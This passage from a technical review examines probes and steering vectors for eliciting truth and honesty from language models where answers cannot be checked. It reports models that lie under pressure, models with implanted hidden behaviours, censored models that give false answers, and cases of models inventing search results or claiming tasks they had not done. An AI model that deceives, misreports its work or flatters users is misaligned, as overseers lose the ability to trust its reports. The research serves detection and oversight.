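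To catch sycophantic lies, developers can include examples of them in a probe's training data. Ying and colleagues identified these lies by checking whether the model changed its answer after hearing the user's opinion, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. Developers could probably collect examples from hard questions the same way, assuming the model's first answer was honest.

### When another property stands out more than truth

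*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tested both routes. The supervised route used a probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied to other tasks. The paper compared this probe with contrast-consistent search, other unsupervised probes, and several ways of prompting the model. All these methods had to judge statements immediately, without written reasoning.

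One set of tests varied the salience of properties other than truth. Llama-3.1-8B had to choose which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was correct. The researchers added a sentence in which a professor endorsed the answer of one randomly chosen solution. This sycophancy cue reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the punctuation of one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion was more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

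The problem also occurred without added cues. One test used prompts about whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly every method's predictions matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness, including those of the probe trained with labels on number comparisons. In a test of detecting sexually explicit online comments, most methods' predictions matched whether the comments were toxic at least as well as whether they were sexually explicit.

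*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed fixing contrast-consistent search by grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately. This didn't appreciably improve accuracy in the test with the professor.

### Uneven data and questions without answers

Real data may also contain very few false or harmful examples. If every claim in the training set is correct, every "Yes" statement is true and every "No" statement is false, so subtracting the average activation for each word should also remove the information about truth. As expected, unsupervised probes did much worse on mathematics when all their training solutions were correct. They should have done worse for the same reason when all the solutions were incorrect, but they did about as well as usual, or better.

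The researchers also tested whether the methods could separate safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones, in which a model downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87 in Llama-3.1-70B. The imbalance couldn't affect this probe because it wasn't trained on the command data.

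In the 8-billion-parameter model, however, the same probe scored only 0.67. When half of its training sequences were safe, contrast-consistent search reached 0.75 in that model, so the activations contained information that the easy direction did not capture. The probe's better result in the larger model fits Bao and colleagues' finding that more capable models represent truth more consistently, but two models are weak evidence for a trend. Unintended differences in style may also have helped some of the methods, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones.

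A good method should also give intermediate scores to statements that are neither true nor false. To test this, the researchers mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value claims, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They measured relative confidence as

relative confidence = ½ Var(*G*) / Var(*X*)

where *G* is the set of scores for the mathematics and *X* is an equal mixture of the mathematical and political scores. If the two kinds of scores had the same distribution, the result would be 50%. If the political scores had the same average but a third of the spread, it would be 90%.

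Every method scored below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, so they were about as confident about political values as about mathematics. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), which summarises the same research, gives two explanations. Some of the unsupervised probes had learned to separate mathematics from politics. Other methods treated the political claims as ordinary facts, and one prompting method marked every liberal answer as correct. A developer who used such a method on a mixture of solvable and unsolvable research questions could not rely on its confidence to tell which were solvable.

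### Combining several directions

A direction other than the most salient one might represent truth, so the researchers combined up to 256 directions, either random ones or the main directions along which contrast pairs differed. In one version, they had each probe label the training data, then added it to the ensemble with a weight of +1 if it agreed with the existing members on more than half of the examples, or −1 if it didn't. This still favours whatever most of the probes detect, which may not be truth.

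Another version used both routes, giving more weight to directions that worked well on the labelled number comparisons. The researchers also trained a single probe on both objectives at once, using the contrast-consistent loss for the unlabelled hard data and ordinary supervised training for the easy data. They hoped the unlabelled data would bring out the concepts relevant to the hard task and the easy labels would exclude the wrong ones.

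The benefits were small and inconsistent. On the political statements, only ensembles built from the main directions made predictions that followed factual correctness more closely than political leaning. But they didn't solve the similar problem with toxic comments, and no method worked reliably on all three challenges. On the command data with few or no malicious examples, no ensemble or combined method scored above 0.75, so adding unlabelled hard data to the easy labels did worse there than using the easy labels alone in the 70-billion-parameter model.

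Even in these tests, the unsupervised methods used some labels. The researchers chose the layer on which contrast-consistent search did best on the original mathematics problems, and chose the sign of each unsupervised direction to maximise its AUROC. They did not test methods that fine-tune the model, including those that train it on labels it generates itself, and these methods may have different weaknesses.

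## Does steering change behaviour reliably beyond the cases it was built from?

A developer might build a steering vector from multiple-choice questions about school chemistry, then use it while a model writes a long analysis of an open problem in biology. The topic, format, length and difficulty would all differ, and so would the model if the developer had since fine-tuned it. Researchers have tested each of these changes to some extent, but they have studied difficulty the least, although it matters most for hard cases.

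### From easier to harder problems

Very few published experiments test steering vectors built from easy problems on harder ones. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the most direct one in *RealControlBench*, though they present it as a test on a different set of problems rather than of easy-to-hard generalization. They built vectors from 160 problems in MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems. Each pair consisted of a correct solution by GPT-5.1 as the positive half and the steered model's own attempt as the negative half. They chose the layer and strength on 60 other problems and kept them fixed. They then tested the vectors on the remaining 280 problems and on two American mathematics contests, the AMC and the AIME. Without steering, Qwen3-8B solved 81% of the MATH500 problems, 60% of the AMC problems and 10% of the AIME problems, so the contests were harder for it.

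| Model | Method | MATH500 | AMC, of 40 | AIME, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 81.4% | 24 | 3 |
| | Prompt | 79.3% | 23 | 6 |
| | Difference in means | 83.9% | 24 | 3 |
| | Main direction of the differences | 82.9% | 24 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 48.6% | 10 | 2 |
| | Prompt | 52.1% | 9 | 2 |
| | Difference in means | 46.1% | 12 | 3 |
| | Main direction of the differences | 49.6% | 14 | 1 |

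The rise from three AIME problems to eight is the most encouraging result, but that is a gain of only five, and a plain prompt gained three. With the same method, Llama solved four more AMC problems but one fewer AIME problem. All five steering methods that Cai and colleagues tried on Qwen improved its MATH500 score, but none improved its AMC score. A developer who had labels only for the easier problems could not have predicted this pattern. The experiment also lacks an upper bound for comparison, because nobody built vectors from solutions to the contest problems.

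A third model, Gemma-2-9B, solved no AIME problems with any method, as expected if steering can only elicit skills a model already has. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found a similar pattern in six models on 12 simple tasks, such as forming plurals. Steering worked best on tasks the unsteered model did well, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.87. If this also holds for research problems, steering will help least on the problems the model is worst at.

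A vector can also raise scores for a reason that has little to do with correctness. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained vectors by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one vector at the last layer closed over half the gap between the original model and a fully trained one. It mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. An effect like this might well carry over to harder problems, because a better way of starting an answer doesn't depend on the problem, but it couldn't help a model choose between two plausible conclusions.

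Steering towards correctness itself has worked less well. In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model on a game that combines six numbers to reach a target. By the end of the model's reasoning, probes could predict with an AUROC of about 0.94 whether its final answer would be right. The team then steered the model with the probes' directions, with differences in means, and with vectors optimised to make correct answers more likely, but none consistently improved its reasoning. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that a direction can classify well but steer poorly, though larger models may behave differently.

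*Room to Reconsider* (2026) describes a similar problem when a user challenges a model's answer. The steering vector was built from the difference between holding firm and giving in, using cases where the model's first answer was right. In Qwen3-4B, steering the model to give in less often also made it correct fewer of its wrong answers. To avoid this, a developer would have to steer only when the first answer was right. A probe could predict whether it was right with an AUROC of 0.81, but using the probe to decide when to steer raised accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, or 1.0 in Qwen3-8B. On hard cases, where more first answers are wrong, steering for firmness could do more harm than good.

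### Why a vector helps on one input and hurts on another

Early steering papers mostly reported average effects, which can hide failures on individual inputs. For example, a vector that raises a score by 3 on 60% of inputs and lowers it by 2 on the rest still raises the average by 1. In 2024, Tan and colleagues looked at individual inputs and found large variation. According to *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), their vectors, built by contrastive activation addition, shifted behaviour the wrong way on 30% to 50% of inputs. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that Tan and colleagues could not steer many behaviours at any layer or strength they tried.

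Braun investigated why some behaviours are harder to steer than others, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences between the two halves of each training pair pointed in similar directions, as measured by the cosine similarity between each difference and the final vector. In the earlier honesty example, the differences (1, 8) and (5, 0) gave the vector (3, 4), and their cosine similarities to it are 0.87 and 0.60. The differences (3, 5) and (3, 3) would give the same vector, but with similarities of 0.99 for both. Braun's results suggest that the second set would produce more reliable steering, but the vector alone isn't enough to tell which set of pairs it came from.

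Steering was also more reliable when the positive and negative activations lay further apart along the vector. Braun measured this separation with the discriminability index d′, the distance between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within each group. In the worked example, the honest projections were 7 and 5, and the dishonest ones were 2 and 0. The averages, 6 and 1, are 5 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 1, so d′ is 5. If the standard deviation were 5, d′ would be 1 and the groups would overlap heavily.

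Changing the wording of the prompts did not remove the problem. Braun compared seven types of training prompt, which produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well overall. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one type also tended to be hard with the others. Braun attributes the problem to using one straight direction for behaviours that the model represents in a more complicated way. For example, if making the model more honest requires different directions in two contexts, their average may not work well in either.

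A developer can calculate both measures from the training pairs without judging any steered output. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses d′ to try to reduce the search for good settings. For hard cases, a developer could at least use the measures to rule out some vectors early. But close agreement among easy pairs doesn't show that hard questions share their direction. Poulis and colleagues found that a truth direction from claims about two cities nearly failed on claims about five cities, and a steering vector could fail in the same way.

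Some vectors are less erratic. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) tested steering that makes a model answer from a supplied text when the text conflicts with what the model learned in training. On 137 questions, steering at a moderate strength improved 10.2% of the answers and made none worse. At a slightly higher strength, it improved 11.7% and made 1.5% worse.

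### New tasks and new models

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested whether steering vectors for writing style still work when the task changes. They built vectors for 36 traits, such as a formal tone or rhyme, from short general questions like "What makes a good cup of coffee?" They then applied them to two models writing summaries and emails.

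Some vectors barely worked or made the text incoherent, even on the kind of question they were built from. Traits that shape a whole response, such as bullet points or a formal tone, were among the easiest to steer in both models. Rhyme and screenplay format were among the hardest. Many traits became weaker in the new tasks, especially in summaries. Writing in the second person transferred poorly in both models, while writing in the style of a tweet became stronger. The scoring may explain part of the change, because Subbiah and colleagues used a different AI judge and scale for the new tasks.

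They also tried steering two traits at once, as a developer might to make a model both honest and careful. They compared several ways of combining vectors, including averaging them, making them perpendicular, and adding them at different layers. Every method lowered the average trait score by at least 15 points out of 100. In Qwen2.5-7B, one method kept coherence at 97 out of 100 but lowered the trait score by 40 points. Another, at a later layer, lowered the trait score by only 20 points but reduced coherence to 76. With four vectors, most methods no longer produced the traits. The best steering strength also seemed to depend on the number of vectors, so each new combination would need more tuning.

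Dependence on the task isn't limited to style. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) reports that, for the same model and method, success varied considerably across eight datasets.

Steering vectors sometimes still work when moved to a related model. Sinii and colleagues found that vectors from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. But vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made the general instruction-tuned 7B model worse, by 34% of the gain it got from its own vectors. A vector that improves one model can therefore harm a closely related one, so a developer would need to test it again after further training.

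### Comparison with prompting

A developer can also prompt a model to be honest, which doesn't require correct labels either, so steering is only worthwhile if it has some advantage over prompting. In 2025, Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench, which tests whether a method can make a model express a given concept while staying fluent and following the user's instructions. Prompting outperformed every steering method they tested, and fine-tuning also did better than steering.

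Later methods have narrowed this gap. Sun and colleagues report that HyperSteer, which produces steering vectors from descriptions, matches prompting on AxBench. It needed about 16,000 training prompts to do this, but it also worked on descriptions it had not seen in training. This shows that steering isn't inherently weaker than prompting at getting a model to express a concept, although it is much easier to check whether a model has expressed a concept than whether it has solved an open problem.

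Ordinary steering vectors are still much less reliable than prompting at making models follow precise instructions. Cai and colleagues built vectors for five requirements, such as writing in lowercase or avoiding commas, and applied them to new questions that did not mention the requirement. The best steering method met the requirements 28% to 39% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 90% to 96% for prompting. No steering method made a model end with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!" When models used software tools over several turns, the best steering methods did slightly better than prompting, but the highest success rate was only 10.5%.

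In the experiment on supplied texts, the unsteered model followed the text in 46.7% of cases. Prompting raised this to 55.5%, steering at its best strength to 58.4%, and direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers, to 75.9%. Steering therefore achieved 40% of the gain from training, without changing the model's weights.

### Methods that carried over further

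Clark reports one of the more favourable results, for AntiPaSTO's trained weight adjustment. The adjustment is trained on the 800 pairs of honest and dishonest prompts. Training rewards it if its +1 and −1 settings shift the model's activations in opposite directions along the difference between the prompts in a pair.

Clark also penalises changes to the next-token probabilities beyond a limit of

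θ = 0.3 √(H + 0.1)

where H measures how uncertain the original model is about the next token. If the model is certain, H is 0 and about 9% of the probability can move to other tokens without a penalty. At H = 1, the limit is 31%. This lets the adjustment change close decisions while discouraging it from breaking words and grammar.

Clark then tested the adjustment on 1,360 unseen moral dilemmas in which honesty conflicts with other values. A method scores higher if it moves choices towards honesty at one setting and away from it at the other. In Gemma-3-1B, AntiPaSTO scored 6.9 times as high as prompting, while simple arithmetic vectors failed entirely. The task changed greatly, from short persona prompts to complicated moral choices, and people can see which way the model moved without agreeing on the right choice. The test does not show that the model's choices became better or that the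 model became more honest about its own work.

The results were also less stable in larger models. AntiPaSTO could still beat prompting there, by 2.5 times in Gemma-3-12B, but this took some searching because the outcome depended more on the random starting values. Clark usually ran three random seeds, and the standard deviation of scores between them was typically 5 to 7 points. Clark did not test the method on new prompts of the kind it was trained on, so we can't tell how much of the effect it lost on the dilemmas.

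In *DiMaS*, Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues (2026) got steering to work on unseen tasks in models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. They wanted to change how fast a simulated robot arm moved or how much it moved up and down. Ordinary steering vectors were unreliable, and trying to increase a property often moved it the same way as trying to decrease it. Yet in parts of the model, a simple classifier could separate activations for fast and slow movements almost perfectly.

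An invented example with one number per activation shows how both can be true. Suppose slow movements have activations of 0 and 10, and fast ones have 14 and 16. A boundary at 12 separates them perfectly. The averages are 5 and 15, so a steering vector adds 10 to each slow activation. This produces 10 and 20, which are both outside the fast range and still 10 apart, because adding a constant doesn't change the spacing. DiMaS instead maps the slow activations onto the fast ones, sending 0 to 14 and 10 to 16.

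For a new activation *h*, DiMaS finds the nearest example in the starting group, looks up its match *T* in the target group, and moves part of the way:

*h*′ = (1 − α)*h* + α*T*

Khayatan and colleagues usually set α to 0.5 because moving the activations all the way made the robot fail more often. Activations stay unchanged if a classifier finds that they already show the wanted property.

In π₀.₅, one of the two robot models, DiMaS significantly slowed the arm on unseen tasks in all three task groups. Steering learned from one group and applied to the most varied group still slowed the arm on average, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.032). On longer tasks, steering reduced speed and success fell from 96% to 90%. Changing vertical movement hurt performance more. When vertical movement was reduced, the arm sometimes stayed too low to lift an object into a basket.

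DiMaS suggests that some steering failures come from moving activations in a straight line, rather than from changing activations at all. Its success would be harder to repeat for truth. The researchers could calculate speed from the robot's own movements, so they could sort activations into groups and check the result without human judgement. DiMaS also relies on finding a similar stored example. If an activation is unlike any of the stored ones, as might happen on a much harder question, the nearest example could be a poor guide.

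### Side effects

Steering can also change behaviour that a developer wanted to keep. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, call this entanglement. They steered three models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, and measured the effects on nine areas of behaviour using 18 datasets. If *y* is a model's score on a dataset outside the target area and *y*′ is its score after steering, then

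entanglement = √(average of (*y*′ − *y*)²)

Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling out. If steering raises one score by 0.2 and lowers another by 0.2, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 0.2.

All the steering methods tested had substantial side effects. Social behaviours, including sycophancy, were the most vulnerable, with scores falling by up to 76%. Suppressing refusal lowered scores on everyday moral judgements by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by as much as 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. A developer trying to make answers more factual might not think to check for political shifts.

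One simple explanation is that the directions overlap. In the worked example, the unit vector for honesty was (0.6, 0.8). If brevity ran along (1, 0), moving an activation by 5 along the honesty direction would also move it by 3 along the brevity direction. Some overlap is unavoidable if a model represents more properties than its activations have dimensions, since there can't be more mutually perpendicular directions than dimensions.

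But overlap explains only part of the problem. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering each of about 50 behaviours affected a full set of 67 in three models. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect. The similarity between two steering directions accounted for at most 23% of the variation in these effects. Similarity also can't explain why steering behaviour A often affected behaviour B differently from how steering B affected A, since it is the same whichever behaviour is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

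Steering towards one behaviour can also change another because of how later layers transform the steering vector. Suppose the steering directions for behaviours A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1). These don't overlap, so comparing them would predict no side effects. But later layers turn the first into (1, 0.5) and the second into (−0.4, 1), where the first number determines how strongly the model shows A and the second how strongly it shows B. Steering towards A therefore increases B by 0.5, while steering towards B reduces A by 0.4. Ong and colleagues got better predictions by estimating how later layers transform a vector. For the larger effects they flagged, they correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases.

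Steering tended to make models either more elaborate, with more initiative and deeper explanations, or more terse. This pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. On hard cases, it could mislead a developer who can't check the answers, because a fuller explanation may look like a better answer.

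## Can steering make a model honest where its answers cannot be checked?

Suppose a model writes a long proof, detects a gap in one step, and presents the proof as complete. A mathematician might need weeks to find the gap, but an honest model would report it. If steering made models reliably honest, developers could ask about work they can't check and at least get the information the model has about it. Developers can build an honesty vector without knowing the answers to hard questions, so honesty is the main test of whether steering can work without labels.

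Models already misreport their own work. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) mentions that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results it knew the user couldn't verify, and that OpenAI's o3 claimed to have completed tasks it had not done.

### Telling lies from mistakes

Comparing a model's answers with the truth can't separate lies from sincere mistakes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) instead compares what a model states under pressure with what it appears to believe. The model lies if the two differ and it intends someone to accept the statement as true. Its accuracy is measured separately, by whether its belief matches the truth.

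Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a simple fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, such as having to write a press statement for an organisation that the true figure would embarrass. To find *B*, Ren and colleagues ask about the fact three times neutrally and, for yes-or-no facts, add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. The table shows how they would score several combinations.

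| Neutral answers | Statement under pressure | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Honest | Accurate |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Lie | Accurate |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | Honest | Inaccurate |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | Lie | Inaccurate |
| Above 5% | Avoids the question | Not a lie | Accurate |
| Conflicting | Not above 5% | Not a lie | No belief |

The honesty score is 1 − P(lie), so an evasive answer scores the same as an honest one. The score does not depend on whether answers are true, so a developer could in principle calculate it for questions nobody can answer. However, Ren and colleagues used only verifiable facts and deliberately left out widely debated ones.

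They tested 30 leading models in early 2025. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). In a separate check, they removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement had been true. Its replies agreed with their labels in 83.6% of cases, which suggests that the test detects something like lying.

Ren and colleagues also tried two ways to make older Llama-2 models more honest. Telling the models to be honest raised their honesty scores by 12.2 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8.8 in the 13-billion-parameter one. The other method trained small additions to the weights to move each model's activations towards those it has when told to be honest. This raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points, respectively. Both models still lied in many cases.

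### Fine-tuning did better than steering in two comparisons

In November 2025, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering in five settings where models make statements they seem to believe are false. The methods used no data about what each model was hiding. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of this research, reports that generic honesty fine-tuning raised honesty from 27% to 65%. Steering had a much weaker effect. Herbster and colleagues report that it reduced the rate of dishonest answers on MASK by only about 15%.

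Some of the models in those five settings were model organisms that researchers had trained to lie. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, shows that researchers often cannot verify that such models believe the opposite of what they say. Casademunt and colleagues avoided this problem by studying censorship in open models from Chinese developers. Qwen3 models often give false answers to questions about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. They occasionally answer the same questions correctly, so they must have at least some of the knowledge.

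Casademunt and colleagues built the test by generating 960 questions on 12 topics and keeping the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, with a limit on the number from each topic. They used 10 questions to tune the methods and 90 to test them. For the reference answers, they sampled 20 responses to each question from GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model of similar ability. They kept the more than 1,500 facts that appeared at least three times and passed a check by another model.

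A fact counted as revealed if a censored model's ten sampled answers to each question stated it more often than they contradicted it. The smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, revealed 26% of the facts without intervention and 73% after honesty fine-tuning. No other method, including steering, came close to 73% in this model. Almost every method improved on the unmodified models, but honesty fine-tuning and two unusual ways of prompting were the most reliable.

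The fine-tuning examples had nothing to do with the censored topics, so they could not have taught the model the missing facts. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning elicited facts the model already knew, though the honesty training may not explain all of the improvement. Training on Alpaca, an ordinary chat dataset, also made the answers more truthful, perhaps by weakening the censorship. When Casademunt and colleagues trained on the same chat questions with answers written by a DeepSeek model, honesty fell. Examples that encouraged honesty worked better than ordinary chat data, but no method removed all the false answers.

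### One direction, several kinds of dishonesty

Herbster and colleagues got much better results from steering. They took the honesty direction described earlier, built from 50 scenarios in which a model either admits or conceals a mistake, and used it in four other settings.

One was MASK, and another was Among Us, a game in which two impostors must lie to the other players, the crewmates, to win. The researchers steered only the impostors. They also steered a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial data, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B, along with a measure of how much steering damaged its answers to ordinary requests.

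| Measure | No steering | Constant vector | Target projection | Mirror projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK honesty | 53.6% | 77.1% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| MASK honesty of the misaligned model | 46.2% | – | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| Games won by the crewmates | 49% | – | 95% | 80% |
| Ordinary answers preferred to the unsteered model's | 50% | About 9% | About 9% | About 42% |

Target steering reduced the rate of dishonest answers on MASK from 46.4% to 18.8%, a reduction of about 60%, compared with 15% in the earlier study. Qwen3.6-27B also improved on MASK and in the game.

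The fourth setting used models from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours. An AI investigator tried to find out what a model was hiding. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, a post about the same research, reports that the investigator succeeded in 42% to 44% of cases without steering, 35% to 39% with the benchmark's own honesty-steering tool, and 83% to 91% when it could steer the model with the new direction.

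In the AuditBench and emergent misalignment tests, the direction extracted from the original model still worked on versions that other researchers had fine-tuned. A developer might therefore be able to extract a direction from a version they trust and use it on later versions they don't. However, some of the reasoning vectors that Sinii and colleagues tested made a closely related model worse.

Steering raised the fine-tuned model's MASK honesty above the original model's but did not make it well behaved, since a model can be honest about its bad advice and still give it. The share of misaligned answers fell from 40.7% without steering to 24.2% with target steering and 20.8% with mirror steering, compared with zero for the original model.

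### What the honesty cost

The last row of the table comes from AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares two answers to an ordinary request. If steering did no harm, the steered model would win about half of its comparisons with the unsteered model. The win rate fell to about 9% both with a constant vector and with target steering, which had the highest honesty score. It stayed near 42% with mirror steering, because that method barely moves tokens close to the boundary.

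This damage makes some of the honesty results harder to interpret. MASK counts a response without a clear claim as not lying, so a model could score better by answering worse. An impostor that plays badly would also lose more games, even if it were no more honest. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* explains that the game experiment left out the constant vector for this reason. But on Llama, target steering did about as much damage to ordinary answers, so the crewmates' 95% win rate is also hard to interpret. The mirror results, 75.5% on MASK and 80% in the game, are more convincing.

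Damage from steering probably doesn't explain the whole effect. In the team's own scenarios, text steered at the chosen settings scored 87 to 89 out of 100 for coherence. In Qwen3.6-27B, target steering improved honesty on MASK without reducing general capabilities.

In 20 simulated conversations of five turns each, all three steering methods kept the model nearly as honest as it was under an honest instruction. The model repeated its own sentences and phrases most when steered with a constant vector. With mirror steering, it repeated them about as often as the honest, unsteered model did.

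The post gives the researchers' own confidence in five claims:

| Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The selective methods, with this direction, work very well for audits before a model's release | 90% |
| Steering only the tokens below the boundary substantially reduces the loss of capability | 80% |
| A direction from the original model survives realistic fine-tuning | 60% |
| The same direction covers untested forms of misalignment, such as exploiting a flawed reward | 50% |
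| Steering can stay on all the time without choosing the threshold and layer for each use | 40% |

They are least confident in the claims that matter most when answers can't be checked. Flawed rewards are the main reason to expect dishonest answers in those cases, and a developer who can't score the answers would struggle to tune the threshold and layer for each new use.

### Why do the studies disagree?

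Herbster and colleagues attribute much of the gap between their results and earlier ones to better contrast data and a thorough search for the right layer. The selective formulas can't be the main reason for their success on MASK, since a constant vector in the same direction reached 77.1%. AuditBench also supports their view that how a vector is built matters. The two honesty-steering tools were tested on the same models, so the large difference in success must come from how each team built and applied its vector.

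How well steering worked depended heavily on the layer. In Llama-3.3-70B, honesty peaked sharply around layer 26 of 80, about 30% of the way through the model. Casademunt and colleagues tried only two layers in each model, at 50% and 75% of its depth, and would have missed such a peak. But their models were from the Qwen family, and the best layer in Qwen3.6-27B was about halfway through. Unless the best layer varies a lot within that family, a poor choice of layer probably doesn't explain why steering did so much worse than fine-tuning on the censored topics.

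A developer may be able to choose which layer to steer without an answer key. Herbster and colleagues found that two measures that didn't involve a judge led to the same settings as their honesty scores. One was how similar the steered answers were to the model's answers when it was instructed to be honest. The other was the probability that the unsteered model assigned to the steered text when given the same instruction. Both measures depend on the instruction making the model honest, which it largely did in these scenarios but might not on censored topics.

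The contrast data differed too. Casademunt and colleagues built one vector from a single pair, in which a model told to be deceptive either admitted or denied its intent. They built another from 306 pairs in which the same sentence, such as a true statement about blue whales, followed an instruction to be either accurate or inaccurate. Because the sentence didn't change, the second vector could capture the instruction's effect on the model's activations, but not what changes when the model hides something. Herbster and colleagues used the model's own honest and dishonest replies, so their direction could capture that change.

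*Caught and Corrected*, an independent post by Glover, also found that this kind of data works well. Glover built a direction from lies that models told without any instruction to deceive, for example to hide a product's defect. Adding this direction raised the share of honest responses from at most 7% to at least 77%, even when the prompt told the model to keep lying. With an instruction to be honest, the share was at most 11%. Glover concluded that the direction represents concealment more than honesty in general.

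But the 306 pairs did contain useful information about the censored lies. Casademunt and colleagues trained a probe on the same pairs, and in the smaller model it detected false answers on censored topics nearly as well as the model did when asked to judge them. Steering with a vector from these pairs still improved truthfulness much less than fine-tuning did. As in the work of Li and colleagues, truthfulness was easier to detect than to steer, though here the probe used logistic regression and the vector used a difference in means.

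The kind of lie may also matter. Herbster and colleagues' contrast scenarios resemble MASK in that the prompt supplies the reason to lie. Censorship comes from training, and the models make false claims in reply to plain questions. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, give a reason to expect methods to work less well when the kind of lie changes. Their trained detectors reached an AUROC of 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones. Ying and colleagues had similar difficulty detecting sycophantic lies with probes trained on other kinds of truth. However, the honesty direction's success on AuditBench, where the concealment also came from training, counts against this explanation.

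The studies also measured different things. On MASK, a model can avoid lying by stating one fact correctly or by not taking a position. To do well on the censorship test, it has to volunteer many facts, and a refusal reveals none. Steering might stop a model from denying a massacre without making it give a full account. Fine-tuning can change both whether the model denies the massacre and how much detail it gives.

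Testing these explanations would require changing one factor at a time, for example by applying Herbster and colleagues' steering direction to the censored questions. Herbster and colleagues mainly compared their method with unsteered models and other steering tools. Those comparisons show that earlier studies underestimated steering, but not that steering makes models more honest than fine-tuning does.

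### An honest model can still be wrong

Steering towards honesty is meant to bring *S* closer to *B*, and nothing in these results shows that it brings *B* closer to *T*. More honesty can even make a model's answers less accurate. Suppose a model's beliefs are correct on a share *p* of yes-or-no questions, and that it lies on a share *l* of them, whether or not its belief is correct. Its statements are then correct on a share

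*p*(1 − *l*) + (1 − *p*)*l*

because a lie about a mistaken belief is true by accident. If it stopped lying, this share would become *p*, a change of *l*(2*p* − 1). With *p* = 0.6 and *l* = 0.4, accuracy would rise from 52% to 60%. With *p* = 0.4, it would fall from 48% to 40%. A model could easily be wrong more than half the time on a set of questions that its training data consistently gets wrong.

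The tests also involve knowledge that the model can easily retrieve. In the scenarios of Herbster and colleagues, the system prompt states the model's mistake, so the model only has to repeat it. MASK can count a model as lying about a fact only if the model has given consistent answers about that fact. On an unsolved problem, the model may have no settled answer to report. A higher MASK score doesn't show that steering would make the model admit this, because the score measures only lies about facts on which the model has a belief.

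It is also harder to find out what a model believes about a hard question. Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark treats a model's consistent answers to neutral questions as its belief, which works if the model lies only under pressure. But the censored Qwen models often give false answers to plain questions. If one did so consistently, MASK would record the falsehood as its belief and count repeating it under pressure as honest. If it sometimes told the truth, MASK would record that it had no belief and would not count its false answers as lies. Training on flawed human grades could have the same effect by teaching a model to give the answer graders prefer, even when asked neutrally. The model could then get an excellent honesty score on the questions where it was misleading its overseers.

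Casademunt and colleagues could detect such falsehoods only because they had reference answers from another model. Those answers might also contain errors, but a developer working on an open question would have none to check against.

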